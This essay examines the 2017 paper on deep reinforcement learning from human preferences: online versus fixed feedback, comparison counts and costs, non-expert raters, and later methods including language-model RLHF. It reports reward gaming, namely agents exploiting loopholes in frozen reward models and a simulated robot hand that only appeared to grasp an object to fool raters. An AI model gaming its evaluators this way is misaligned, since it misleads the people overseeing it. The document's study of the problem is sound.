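The Atari reward model trained only on the most recent 3,000 comparisons, looping through them continuously. This gave more weight to the agent's latest behaviour. The 170 or so answers from the last stage made up almost 6% of those 3,000 comparisons, but would have made up about 3% of the full 5,500. On the hardware used, the reward model typically processed one comparison for every ten steps of the agent, so a full loop took 30,000 steps, or less than a minute at the speed of a day-long run. A new answer could therefore start to change the agent's rewards almost immediately.

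The buffer also discarded old answers. On the schedule above, it filled up just before 10 million steps and began dropping the oldest comparisons, starting with those of random play. By the end of training, it held no comparisons from before about 6.7 million steps. The reward model could still retain some of what it had learned from the discarded comparisons, but it no longer trained on them. The robot tasks used too few comparisons to fill the buffer.

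### What happens when the questions stop

One of the 2017 ablations, "no online queries", collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, so the agent had to learn from a reward model that received no further answers. It performed poorly, which Christiano and colleagues found particularly interesting. On the robot tasks, this condition had as many synthetic labels as the full method. On Atari, it had 5,000 instead of 5,500, a difference too small to explain much.

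The paper's example was Pong, a simple version of table tennis in which a player scores when the opponent misses the ball. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

The explanation is that the reward model had learned from early clips, in which a randomly moving paddle missed most balls and rarely won a point. If the model learns to give −1 for a missed ball and 0 for everything else, an agent that wins every point earns 0, and so does one that keeps the rally going for ever, so the learned reward does not favour winning. The model may have been accurate on the clips it was trained on, but the agent no longer behaved as it had in those clips.

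With online feedback, clips of the long rallies would go to a person (or, in the ablations, to the program) for comparison. In some clips the agent would score by chance, and those clips would be preferred. The reward model would then learn to reward scoring, the half of the task it had missed. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally needs to be "intertwined" with reinforcement learning "rather than provided statically".

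The ablation tested fixed feedback under unfavourable conditions, though. If the comparisons all came from an untrained agent, as the description suggests, the reward model had almost no examples of competent play. A fixed set of comparisons that included competent play might have worked much better.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) provides a fairer test. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, where the models had learned from clips of the agent at every stage of training. They froze these models and used them to train new agents from scratch. This did not work significantly better than learning the reward and the policy together in any of the nine games, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration. The agents found loopholes in the reward models, so their predicted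 reward rose while their game scores collapsed.

When people keep answering questions, they can mark a loophole as bad once it appears often enough in the clips, but this doesn't prevent the problem entirely. Ibarz and colleagues also saw the game score drop temporarily during online training while the predicted reward increased, especially when the labels contained mistakes. These agents recovered, unlike the agents with frozen reward models.

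### Concurrency was new, but was it necessary?

Online feedback was not new in 2017. The Paris group's 2011 method already alternated between asking about the latest behaviour and improving the policy, as did the 2016 method of Wirth and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues instead ran these steps concurrently, but no ablation isolates the effect of this change. The "no online queries" condition only shows what happens without new answers. Testing concurrency would have required a version that collected the same answers throughout training but paused the agent while the reward model learned from them.

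The 2018 follow-up comes closest to such a version. Ibarz and colleagues went back to alternating between training the agent and updating the reward model. They divided training into 500 iterations of 100,000 agent steps and updated the reward model only between iterations. In the experiments with human raters, people labelled clips only about every six hours, or once every 12 iterations, so the agent took about 1.2 million steps between batches of labels.

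Without demonstrations and with 6,800 synthetic labels, this system scored about 100 on Breakout, compared with 20 for the 2017 system, and 1,600 on Enduro, compared with 0. On BeamRider it scored 3,000, compared with 10,000. These scores show that a deep agent can learn Atari games from comparisons when training alternates, but not which arrangement is better, because the two systems also used different reinforcement learning algorithms and slightly different numbers of labels. The methods in *B-Pref* also alternate.

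Asynchronous training was mainly a practical solution to slow and irregular human answers. It was useful for a team whose contractors worked in shifts and whose computers ran overnight, but later researchers could leave it out without giving up online feedback.

### Reusing old experience

A2C and TRPO are on-policy algorithms, so they learn from the current policy's behaviour and then discard that data. This keeps outdated rewards out of memory but requires a lot of new experience. Off-policy algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them many times, so the stored rewards are wrong if the reward model has since changed. For example, an early reward model might give a robot 0.8 for lunging forward. After more comparisons, it might give −0.2 for the same movement, but the stored reward would still be 0.8 and would teach the robot to lunge.

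*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by recalculating the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changed. This relabelling significantly improved performance in an ablation on a simulated four-legged robot, with ten runs per condition.

PEBBLE also replaced the random behaviour at the start of training. For the first 10,000 steps, it rewarded the robot for reaching states far from those it had already visited, measured by the distance to a near neighbour in the robot's stored experience. The first clips then showed a wider range of movements, so the teacher had more meaningful comparisons to make. When Lee and colleagues added this stage to their reimplementation of the 2017 method, performance improved on two of three walking and running tasks.

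Relabelling had precedents. Wirth and colleagues recalculated the rewards of stored transitions in 2016, on small problems. In the 2018 Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues computed rewards afresh whenever the agent reused old experience, instead of storing them. PEBBLE's ablation showed how much relabelling mattered, and its results made off-policy learning a strong alternative to the algorithms of 2017. PEBBLE still collected feedback in separate sessions, so it kept online feedback but not asynchronous training.

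### Can the finished reward train another agent?

If the reward model and the agent learn together, a good agent does not prove that the reward model is good. The model may have given the agent useful guidance at each stage of training without ever representing the whole task. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing learned rewards and training new agents on them, as the 2018 study had done, and also looked for causes of failure.

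They used a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, and synthetic labels with random errors that followed the Bradley–Terry formula. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between questions, so that its total training ranged from one million to eight million steps. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. When the original agents trained for longer, they did better, but the new agents did worse.

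McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the effect comes from the clips used to train the reward model. An agent that trains for longer between questions soon becomes good, and most of its clips then show good running. The reward model learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but gets little information about how to go from falling over to running, which is what a new agent must learn first. The effect did not appear in their simpler experiments on a grid.

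In one of those grid experiments, the agent had to stay inside one of two connected rooms. The original agents rarely left it, so the reward models had little data about the other room and sometimes gave it a high reward by mistake. Some new agents then went there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging an ensemble of five reward models lowered these mistaken rewards, and every new agent did at least as well as the original one. The ensemble made almost no difference to the original agents. Experiments like those of 2017 may therefore not show an ensemble's main benefit, because they evaluated only the agent that had learned alongside the reward model.

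McKinney and colleagues argue that if a learned reward cannot train a new agent, the method has learned a policy from preferences and used the reward only as an aid. By this standard, it is unclear whether the method learned a reward or only a policy in the 2017 Atari experiments. Training started with random behaviour and used many early comparisons, which should have helped the reward model guide a new agent. But the buffer later discarded those comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues did not report trying to train a new agent on a finished reward model. Someone who only wants a program that plays Pong can mostly ignore this question, but it is important for anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or inspect it to find out what people asked for.

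### Online and fixed feedback for language models

Developers of language models have often collected their comparisons in advance, contrary to the 2017 paper's advice. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is wasteful. It compared several schedules for a language model with nine billion parameters. In the offline version, the original model wrote all the answers. In the periodic version, an updated model wrote new answers after every 25,600 comparisons, and training then restarted from the beginning with all the data so far. In the online version, both the reward model and the language model changed a little after every 64 comparisons, much as both networks kept changing in 2017.

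Asghari and colleagues' best algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training with 200,000. The algorithm also estimated the uncertainty of its rewards and used it to choose which answers to compare, so online feedback alone does not account for the gain. Earlier online methods had collapsed after some training, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. The comparisons came from a larger reward model instead of people, and its choices followed the same formula the learner assumed, so the gain with real people may be smaller.

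Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer a theoretical explanation. They analyse a method that trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Their central quantity is coverage, which describes how well the answers in the data represent those the ideal model would give. Let C be a number that is larger when coverage is worse, and let ε be the error that remains after training. Apart from constant factors, the number of comparisons grows as

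C / ε² for fixed data, and C × ln(1/ε) for online data.

For an error of 0.1, this is 100C compared with about 2.3C. Each round of online feedback improves the model, so it writes answers closer to the ideal, and comparisons of those answers are more informative. The fixed-data result is a worst case, and the online result requires large enough batches and a simplified type of model.

The Pong ablation looks like an extreme case of poor coverage, since random play includes almost none of what a good player does. A language model that already writes fluently starts from a much better position, which may be why fixed comparisons have been useful for language models. Kim and colleagues also show that continuous questioning is not always necessary. In their model, two rounds are enough if the answers to be compared are chosen carefully enough.

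*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes in a review of such methods that online feedback can expose errors that fixed comparisons hide, but that it depends on what the learner produces. Asking more questions cannot remove this limit. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the 2018 agents made no progress from comparisons alone because they almost never did anything worth preferring. They began to learn only after an expert showed them how to play.

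## How many comparisons did it need, and was that efficient?

Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The human time needed to teach an agent depends on both the number of comparisons and how long each one takes. The paper's best-known figures, "less than 1%" and "about 0.1%", refer to the share of the agent's experience that a person sees.

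### Comparisons, hours and percentages

The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. The table uses this range to estimate the human time for each kind of run, and its last column gives the total playing time of the clips, counting both in each pair.

| Run | Comparisons | Human time at 3–5 seconds each | Behaviour shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot benchmark task | 700 | 35–58 minutes | 35 minutes |
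| Half-cheetah moving on one leg | 800 | 40–67 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Hopper backflip | 900 | 45–75 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Enduro, staying level with other cars | 1,300 | 65–108 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Atari benchmark game | 5,500 | 4.6–7.6 hours | 5.1 hours |

Christiano and colleagues say the feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. To give 5,500 answers in five hours, people had to answer every 3.3 seconds, near the fast end of the range of response times. In their introduction, they give a lower minimum of fifteen minutes. At three seconds each, that is enough time for about 300 answers, fewer than in any of the human runs they describe.

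Other people may label more slowly. In *Reproduction of OpenAI and DeepMind's Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an independent re-implementation published as code, collecting 500 human answers on Enduro took about an hour, or about seven seconds per answer. Labelling speed was the main bottleneck in that project.

The share of experience is easy to work out for Atari. The 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain

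5,500 × 2 × 25 = 275,000 steps,

which is 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a run. This agrees with the published "less than 1%" but is more than five times the "about 0.1%" that Christiano and colleagues gave on the conference website and Leike and colleagues repeated in DeepMind's announcement.

For two of the new behaviours, people saw a higher share of the agent's experience. OpenAI reported that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience, so the 45 minutes in the clips were about 1.1% of it. The Enduro agent that stayed level with other cars trained for 4 million frames. If these frames are the agent's steps, people saw 1.6% of them. The figure of 0.1% does not fit any of these runs. The 700 pairs for the robot benchmarks contain between 21,000 and 84,000 steps, so the runs would have to be 21 to 84 million steps long for that figure to be right.

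Christiano and colleagues also claimed to have reduced "interaction complexity by roughly 3 orders of magnitude", but they didn't show the calculation. On Atari, the agent took about 180 steps for every step that a person saw, and about 9,100 steps for every comparison that a person made. The claimed reduction, a factor of about 1,000, falls between these two ratios.

A low share does not necessarily mean that the method saves human effort. If an agent needed 500 million steps to learn from the same 5,500 comparisons, the share would fall to 0.055%, but people would have worked just as long. Hours of human work are a more informative measure. Watching all 50 million steps at normal speed would take more than 900 hours, and the contractors spent about five. The reward model therefore cut human time by a factor of about 180 compared with having a person reward the agent directly throughout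 training.

### Many short questions instead of a few long ones

Earlier preference-based methods often needed only a few dozen comparisons or fewer. In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues estimated that they needed about a hundred times as many comparisons as the Paris group but less than ten times as much human time, because the Paris group's expert judged whole trajectories rather than short clips. If judging a long trajectory takes 40 seconds and comparing two clips takes four, then 15 trajectories take ten minutes and 700 pairs of clips take about 47 minutes. That is about 47 times as many judgments in less than five times the time.

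The conference version estimates that whole trajectories "would require about an order of magnitude more human time per data point". This figure is hypothetical, because a program had answered most of the earlier questions and nobody had timed a person answering them.

#### How long should a clip be?

People need some time to understand even a very short clip. Christiano and colleagues found that beyond a certain length, the time to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length, and they tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. They added in the conference version that in early experiments, cutting clips below one to two seconds hardly reduced the time people needed.

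An example with invented numbers shows why this length made sense. Suppose a person needs 2.5 seconds to understand the situation, plus one second for every second of the clip. In an hour, they can judge 1,385 pairs of clips lasting a tenth of a second, 900 pairs lasting 1.5 seconds, or 288 pairs lasting ten seconds. Compared with 1.5-second clips, the shortest clips yield about 50% more answers, but each answer covers only a fifteenth as much behaviour. Ten-second clips yield about two thirds fewer answers, and each one leaves more doubt about which moment mattered.

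Christiano and colleagues reported that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. In an ablation on the robot tasks, they replaced the clips with single time steps and kept the number of synthetic labels at 700. The results differed greatly, and they judged that single time steps would have needed significantly more comparisons to do as well as clips. Keeping the number of labels fixed was reasonable, because people compared short clips nearly as fast as single time steps. They did not run this test on Atari, where even the reward for one moment depends on four successive frames.

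Comparing clips instead of single steps also reduces ties. Points are rare in many Atari games, so two clips often both earn nothing and get a synthetic label marking them equal. Suppose a game gives a point on one step in 50, at random. Two single steps would then tie about 96% of the time, while two clips of 25 steps would tie about 46% of the time. In the experiments, ties never made up a large majority of the labels.

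In PEBBLE, the more efficient method of 2021, Lee and colleagues also found that a four-legged robot learned better from comparisons of longer clips than of single steps, and suggested that longer clips provide more context. A program compared the clips by adding up their rewards, so in this experiment the context can only have helped the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had noticed a separate benefit for people, who often found longer Atari clips easier to compare.

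### Keeping the goal out of the environment

A label count means little if the agent can also learn the task from other clues, so the 2017 experiments hid the Atari scores and the ends of attempts from the agent.

The score would have been an easy clue for the reward model. Its input was four successive frames, so it could have detected a point from a change in the digits without learning what hitting an enemy ship looks like. A few comparisons might have been enough to teach it that larger numbers are better.

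The end of an attempt can reveal the goal even without any comparisons. Suppose an untrained reward model gives a hopping robot about +1 at every step. If the attempt ends when the robot falls, a robot that falls loses all later rewards, so it learns to stay upright. In the experiments, a penalty replaced these early endings, and the robot had to learn from the comparisons that falling was bad. On Atari, the program that produced the synthetic labels treated the end of a game as a penalty in every game except Pong.

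In their appendix, Christiano and colleagues say that the agent received no signal when it lost a life, but they also list "life loss ending an episode" among the standard Atari settings they used. Perhaps this setting applied only to the agents that learned from the true score.

The method still had some help from the true reward, because the settings of its reinforcement learning algorithms came from earlier work on tasks with known rewards, where researchers could check which settings worked. Someone with an entirely new task cannot do this. However, Christiano and colleagues used the same settings for the backflip and the other new behaviours, which suggests that the settings did not need to be tuned for each goal.

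### What more labels bought

With synthetic labels, Christiano and colleagues could vary the number of comparisons without hiring more people. On the robot tasks, they tried 350, 700 and 1,400. With 700, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, although training tended to be less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better than the agents trained on the true reward.

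For Atari, the main text of both versions gives the same three numbers, 350, 700 and 1,400. This is evidently a mistake carried over from the passage on robots, since the next paragraph discusses results with 3,300 synthetic labels and the ablations used 5,500. The results varied a good deal from game to game:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 labels were enough to match the true reward or come close.
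- In Seaquest and Qbert, the agents eventually got near that level but learned more slowly.
- In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved substantially but never caught up. The Breakout agent reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels.
- In Enduro, the agents struggled with synthetic labels, as they did with the true reward.

More labels helped in some games, but a shortage of labels was not always what limited the agent. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, the 2018 follow-up, tested this more systematically by comparing agents given 6,800 labels with agents given a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. In Hero, extra labels did not help agents that had no demonstrations of expert play. In Qbert, agents with demonstrations did better with 1,100 labels than agents without them did with 6,800. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach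 a given level of performance.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to how little information comparisons provide, which they estimate at only a few hundred bits per hour. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so someone who answers every three to five seconds and never declares a tie can provide at most 720 to 1,200 bits an hour. The actual amount is lower because many answers are predictable.

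When an agent cannot collect new experience, the same number of labels can also work much better in one game than in another. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform and benchmark for learning from several kinds of human feedback, used 2,000 labelled pairs per Atari game and trained agents on recorded play. On Enduro, agents scored 189.5 with synthetic labels and 196.9 with the true reward. On Breakout, they scored 3.0 with synthetic labels and 79.9 with the true reward. The Breakout score with the true reward varied widely over the three runs, but not enough to explain the gap.

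It is also unclear how much the reward model generalises from its labels. *Reproduction of OpenAI and DeepMind's Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* raises the possibility that in a game as simple as Enduro, people compare almost every possible position of the car on the track. The network could then succeed largely by memorising examples. If so, the number of comparisons would have to grow quickly as the situations in a task became more varied, and the low counts on these benchmarks would be a poor guide to how many comparisons harder problems need.

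### Did 1,400 labels really beat the true reward?

On the robot tasks, 1,400 synthetic labels worked slightly better than the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that reward shaping might be the reason. The conference reviewer who found this result "highly unexpected" was not satisfied by their explanation and thought that synthetic labels should do strictly worse.

The reviewer was right that the labels cannot contain more information about the task than the rewards a program used to compute them. But an agent with limited training time may learn faster from a less accurate reward if that reward arrives earlier. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that some ways of shaping a reward leave the best policies unchanged. The optimal advantage that Knox and colleagues analysed is a reward shaped in this way.

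In Pong, comparisons could produce some shaping by accident. The true reward is 1 for winning a point and nothing for hitting the ball. If the hit and the point usually fall within the same clip, the reward model can give 0.3 for the hit and 0.7 for the point without changing the clip's total. The agent then receives some reward as soon as it hits the ball. A clip with a hit but no point should tie with a clip that has neither, but its total is now 0.3, so the formula gives it a 57% chance of being preferred. This error raises the loss on the tie only from 0.693 to 0.704, so training does little to correct it.

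*Reproduction of OpenAI and DeepMind's Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports something very similar. A graph of the rewards learned from synthetic Pong labels seemed to show a small positive reward whenever the agent hit the ball. The reproduction did not measure whether the agent learned faster as a result, and Pong is a game, while the surprising result occurred in robot tasks.

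The advantage over the true reward did not reappear in later comparisons on simulated robots. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues used 1,400 synthetic labels on three walking and running tasks, with ten runs for each. Their method matched its counterpart trained on the true reward but did not exceed it. They also re-implemented the 2017 method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, and even with up to 2,100 labels it could not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward. These results suggest that the advantage is not a general property of learning from comparisons, but they do not show that the original curves were wrong, because the tasks and algorithms differ from those of 2017.

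The scale of the rewards or the bonus for varied choices could also explain the advantage, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged. One test would be to train one agent on the true reward, with the same rescaling and bonus, and another on the finished learned reward. If the first agent did as well as the second, shaping would not be needed to explain the advantage. The 2017 curves average only five runs, so chance may also have contributed to a slight difference.

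### Twenty-five dollars of computing, thirty-six of labour

Christiano and colleagues worked out the cost of an Atari run in a footnote to the preprint. A rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card cost about $700 a month, and training took about a day, so the computing cost about $25. They estimated that 5,000 labels took five hours of labour, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

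"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concludes from these figures that "we are already hitting diminishing returns" on reducing the amount of feedback, since computing already cost about as much as labour. This is only partly convincing. Labels accounted for $36 of the run's $61 cost, so halving their number would have saved $18, or 30% of the total, and needing only a tenth of them would have saved about $32, more than half. Further reductions would have saved little, but the method had not reached that point in 2017.

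The estimate is also on the low side for labour. It assumes 3.6 seconds per answer, and at the later re-implementation's pace of about seven seconds, labour would have cost about twice as much. It also leaves out the five minutes contractors first spent playing the game, any time they spent waiting for clips, and the researchers' work writing instructions and organising shifts. The computing figure, in turn, leaves out failed runs. The robot tasks cost less to label, at $4 to $7 each for the same wage.

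The conference version omits both the footnote and the remark about diminishing returns. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues departed from the preprint's view and wrote that people might have to review several thousand pairs of clips, a number that would have to fall before the method could solve real-world problems.

Akrour was more critical in his 2024 talk. He said that current deep methods need "an unrealistic amount of feedback (500+)", orders of magnitude more than earlier methods that actively generated their questions. Whether 500 comparisons is realistic depends on how long each one takes. At the contractors' speed, they take 25 to 42 minutes. But Akrour wanted to use preferences to advise farmers on when to plant, water and fertilise their crops. If it takes five minutes to compare the results of two such plans, 500 comparisons take about 42 hours.

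The 2017 cost estimate also assumes that anyone can supply the answers. Akrour wanted advice that suited an individual farmer, whose preferences might differ from a neighbour's, and he noted that dividing the comparisons among several contractors, as in 2017, defeats the purpose of personalisation. A number of labels that is practical to collect for a video game can therefore be too many for one farmer to supply.

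### Later methods and their label counts

PEBBLE is the clearest case of a later method that needed fewer comparisons for the same behaviour. Lee and colleagues taught the hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, compared with 900 in 2017. At four seconds each, 50 comparisons take less than four minutes. Both teams made the comparisons themselves and published videos of the results, but nobody measured whether the two backflips were equally good.

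Other new behaviours in the same study needed 50 to 200 comparisons. With 200, a two-legged robot learned to walk on both legs, whereas an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward had earned the maximum score using only one. The reduction was smaller on the standard walking and running tasks, where PEBBLE was tested with 400, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels. Lee and colleagues reported that it matched training on the true reward with 1,400. The 2017 method needed half as many to come close to the true reward on its own robot tasks, but those tasks were different, and a re-implementation of it did worse than PEBBLE on PEBBLE's tasks, even with more labels.

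These counts depend on correct answers. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues criticised earlier experiments, including their own, for using a simulated teacher that never makes mistakes. Both PEBBLE and the re-implemented 2017 method did fairly well when the teacher's answers were all correct, but often did poorly when some were wrong. Training with real people therefore probably takes more comparisons than training with a simulated teacher that is always right.

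Researchers have since tried to get more out of each answer. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a method that lets the reward model label additional pairs itself when it is confident of the answer. It also cuts shorter clips from those people have already compared and assumes the preference still holds. Both techniques produce more training data without more human labeling, but if the reward model is confident and wrong, its mistake becomes a training label.

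Another approach is to ask better questions. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) lists several such methods among the successors to PEBBLE. One, QPA (Hu and colleagues, 2024), draws its questions only from the agent's most recent behaviour, because questions that look informative may not help the current policy. Akrour reports that QPA improved on earlier methods while using a single reward model and choosing randomly among recent clips. He also wonders whether people would find such similar clips hard to rank.

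Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, went further and changed how the agent produces the behaviour to ask about. Their agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to imagine possible trajectories. It then chooses actions by a score that can be simplified to

expected reward + bonus for uncertainty,

where the uncertainty covers the reward, the environment and the long-run value of situations. The agent therefore seeks out behaviour that may be good but that it does not yet understand well. APRIL had used a similar principle in 2012, on much smaller problems. When the agent has used up its allowance of comparisons, it stops planning in this way and follows its learned policy.

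Nabail and colleagues found that this method succeeded earlier than methods without such planning, including PEBBLE's successors, on most of their simulated robot-arm tasks. They emphasise efficiency in how much experience the agent needs, and their theoretical guarantee also concerns the number of attempts in the environment. An agent can learn from less experience without asking fewer questions, and they still describe the efficient use of human feedback as a challenge. A program supplied the answers in their experiments too.

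Current experiments still use many more comparisons than the 50 used for the backflip. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) examines learning from several simulated experts, some of whom may systematically give wrong answers. Its experiments use between 500 and 5,000 comparisons for a walking robot that PEBBLE had also trained in 2021. Unreliable experts make the problem harder, so these numbers do not directly measure progress since 2021. But even 500 comparisons is at the level that Akrour considered unrealistic.

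## What did the non-expert raters show?

The estimate of $36 in labour for an Atari run assumes that people on the minimum wage can do the labelling. Christiano and colleagues called their raters "non-expert", and most were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. The paper thanks four contractors by name and "other contractors", but does not report how many raters took part, what experience they had or how often they agreed with one another.

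### The written guide

Contractors received a short description of each task. For the hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was for its "center", the joint closest to the pointy end, to move right. Moving left was worse than standing still, and height was the tiebreaker. For the ant, a four-legged robot, the first priority was standing upright. Speed to the right mattered only when both robots being compared were upright or neither was.

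On Atari, contractors first played the game themselves for five minutes, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. They then received a list of good and bad events, such as this one for BeamRider: "shoot enemy ships (good), and don't get shot (very bad)". They were told to treat clips that began after the player had died as "purely average play", and any clip that might contain even one frame of the player dying as "definitely bad".

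These instructions specified much of the goal. For an arm that has to reach a target, they say that "being near for a while and far for a while is worse" than staying at an intermediate distance. If one arm is 0 cm from the target for half the clip and 2 cm away for the other half, while another stays 1 cm away throughout, both average 1 cm, so a reward based on distance would score them equally. The average squared distance is 2 cm² for the first arm and 1 cm² for the second, so a reward based on squared distance would rank the second higher, as the instructions do. Christiano and colleagues thus made a choice in the instructions that a programmer would normally make when writing a reward formula.

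The contractors therefore mostly applied a goal that the researchers had already written down. They judged from a second or two of video whether the events in the guide had happened. This was still useful, because it is much harder to write a formula that detects a destroyed enemy ship in the pixels of a screen than to write that shooting one is good. The benchmark experiments tested whether people with little training can turn a short written goal into usable labels, but not whether the method can learn what people want when nobody has put it into words.

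### Human labels compared with synthetic labels

On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were typically as effective as about 350 to 700 synthetic ones. On most Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons worked as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic ones, which always agree with the game score. Often they worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic comparisons, which is 40% fewer.

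In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the shortfall on Atari: labelling mistakes, the uneven pace of labelling, and inconsistency between contractors who worked on the same run. They did not measure how much each factor mattered.

Human labels worked significantly better than synthetic ones on the ant task. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to their instruction that raters prefer robots that were standing upright, which gave the agent a useful intermediate goal. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus worked less well. The result is weak evidence about the judgement of non-experts, because it compares two rules that researchers wrote, one in English and one in code.

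In Enduro, the contractors themselves supplied the helpful intermediate goal. Their guide mentioned only passing cars and not being passed, but they rewarded progress towards passing. The agent trained on their feedback beat the one trained by the same algorithm on the true score, and did about as well as DQN, a different reinforcement learning algorithm that also learned from the score. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues called the Enduro results superhuman.

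The clearest failure was Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. With human labels, the agent never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate. Leike and colleagues wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, naming Qbert and Breakout. Agents with synthetic labels did improve at Breakout, so Leike and colleagues presumably meant the run with human labels.

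The human results come from a single run per task, while the synthetic results are averages of several. Training on learned rewards was not very stable, so a second run with the same contractors could have ended quite differently. Claims about individual tasks, such as the ant, are therefore less certain than the broader finding that agents can learn from contractors' answers, which held on most of the tasks.

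One author, rather than a contractor, labelled the clips for Reacher (the arm task) and Cheetah (a running robot) because time was short. The team did not have contractors and experts label the same task, so the experiments don't show how much expertise would have helped.

### Behaviours without a score

Christiano and colleagues also taught agents three behaviours for which the benchmarks had no reward:

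- The hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time and then repeating the movement (900 comparisons).
- The half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to move forward on one leg (800 comparisons).
- The Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them (about 1,300 comparisons). It stayed almost exactly level for a substantial part of the game, although changes in the background confused it.

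Enduro provides the most direct evidence that comparisons can determine what an agent does. The game and the learning algorithm's settings were the same as in the benchmark experiment, but the goal was nearly the opposite. An agent that had merely picked up the usual goal from the game's design would have overtaken the other cars. A benchmark cannot rule out this influence so easily, because its designers built the environment around the same goal that the researchers try to teach.

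The new behaviours are weaker evidence about non-experts, because the authors supplied all the labels. An author knows that the answers train a reward model and can deliberately favour a half-finished rotation early on, which a contractor might not think to do. Leike and colleagues nevertheless used the backflip as an example of what feedback from a non-expert could teach. The introduction to the conference version also credits "a non-expert human" with both the standard tasks and the new behaviours, whereas the preprint's introduction does so only for the standard tasks. The contractors' guide does include an "even mode" for Enduro, so the team may have planned or tried to use contractors for that behaviour.

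Without a score, people had to judge success from videos, which can mislead them. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. An expert watching from the same angle would have seen the same picture, so the contractors' inexperience was not necessarily to blame.

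### Other people who trained agents

People had been training agents for years before 2017, often by approving or disapproving of behaviour as it happened. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2011) had a person train a simulated artificial arm. The arm's controller received electrical signals from a volunteer's muscles and had to learn when to reach, relax or pull back. The trainer watched the arm on a screen, with the target position drawn over it, and pressed keys to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. After less than ten minutes of training, the arm was in the right position most of the time, even with muscle signals from a different day. The key presses were used directly as the reward, without a reward model to replace the trainer.

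*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method called COACH five months before the preprint by Christiano and colleagues. The researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer, who was one of the paper's authors, used a game controller to send it scores of +1, +4 or −1. The robot saw through a camera, but the researchers had hand-designed its image features around the colours of the ball and a cylinder.

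#### Scores depend on what people expect

MacGlashan and colleagues also ran an experiment with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal by a short route without crossing certain squares. They scored each step on a scale from −50 to 50. In the first two attempts, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. On the third attempt, every group saw the dog take the same acceptable but indirect route.

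People gave the first step of that route an average score of +9.8 if their dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had been acceptable, and −10.8 if it had been good. They were evidently scoring the step relative to what they had come to expect of the dog.

Shifting standards are a problem for any system that treats scores as a fixed measure of quality. If the contractors of 2017 had scored clips, they might have given mediocre play a high score early in training and a low one later, and the reward model would have had to fit both. A rater comparing two clips side by side can apply the same standard to both. This may be one reason Christiano and colleagues found comparisons more consistent than scores, although neither team tested the explanation.

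#### Fifteen minutes of bowling

Three months after the 2017 preprint, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the earlier TAMER framework by training a deep network on people's ratings of an agent's play in an Atari game. Nine people each taught their own agent to play Bowling from screen images. They first played two games themselves and practised giving feedback for ten minutes, then trained the agent for 15 minutes, typically giving about 1,000 ratings.

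The agents' average score passed their trainers' average after seven minutes. Six of the nine trainers trained an agent that bowled better than they did. Another nine people used the original TAMER, which uses a linear model instead of a deep network, and their agents did not learn to play usefully in the same time.

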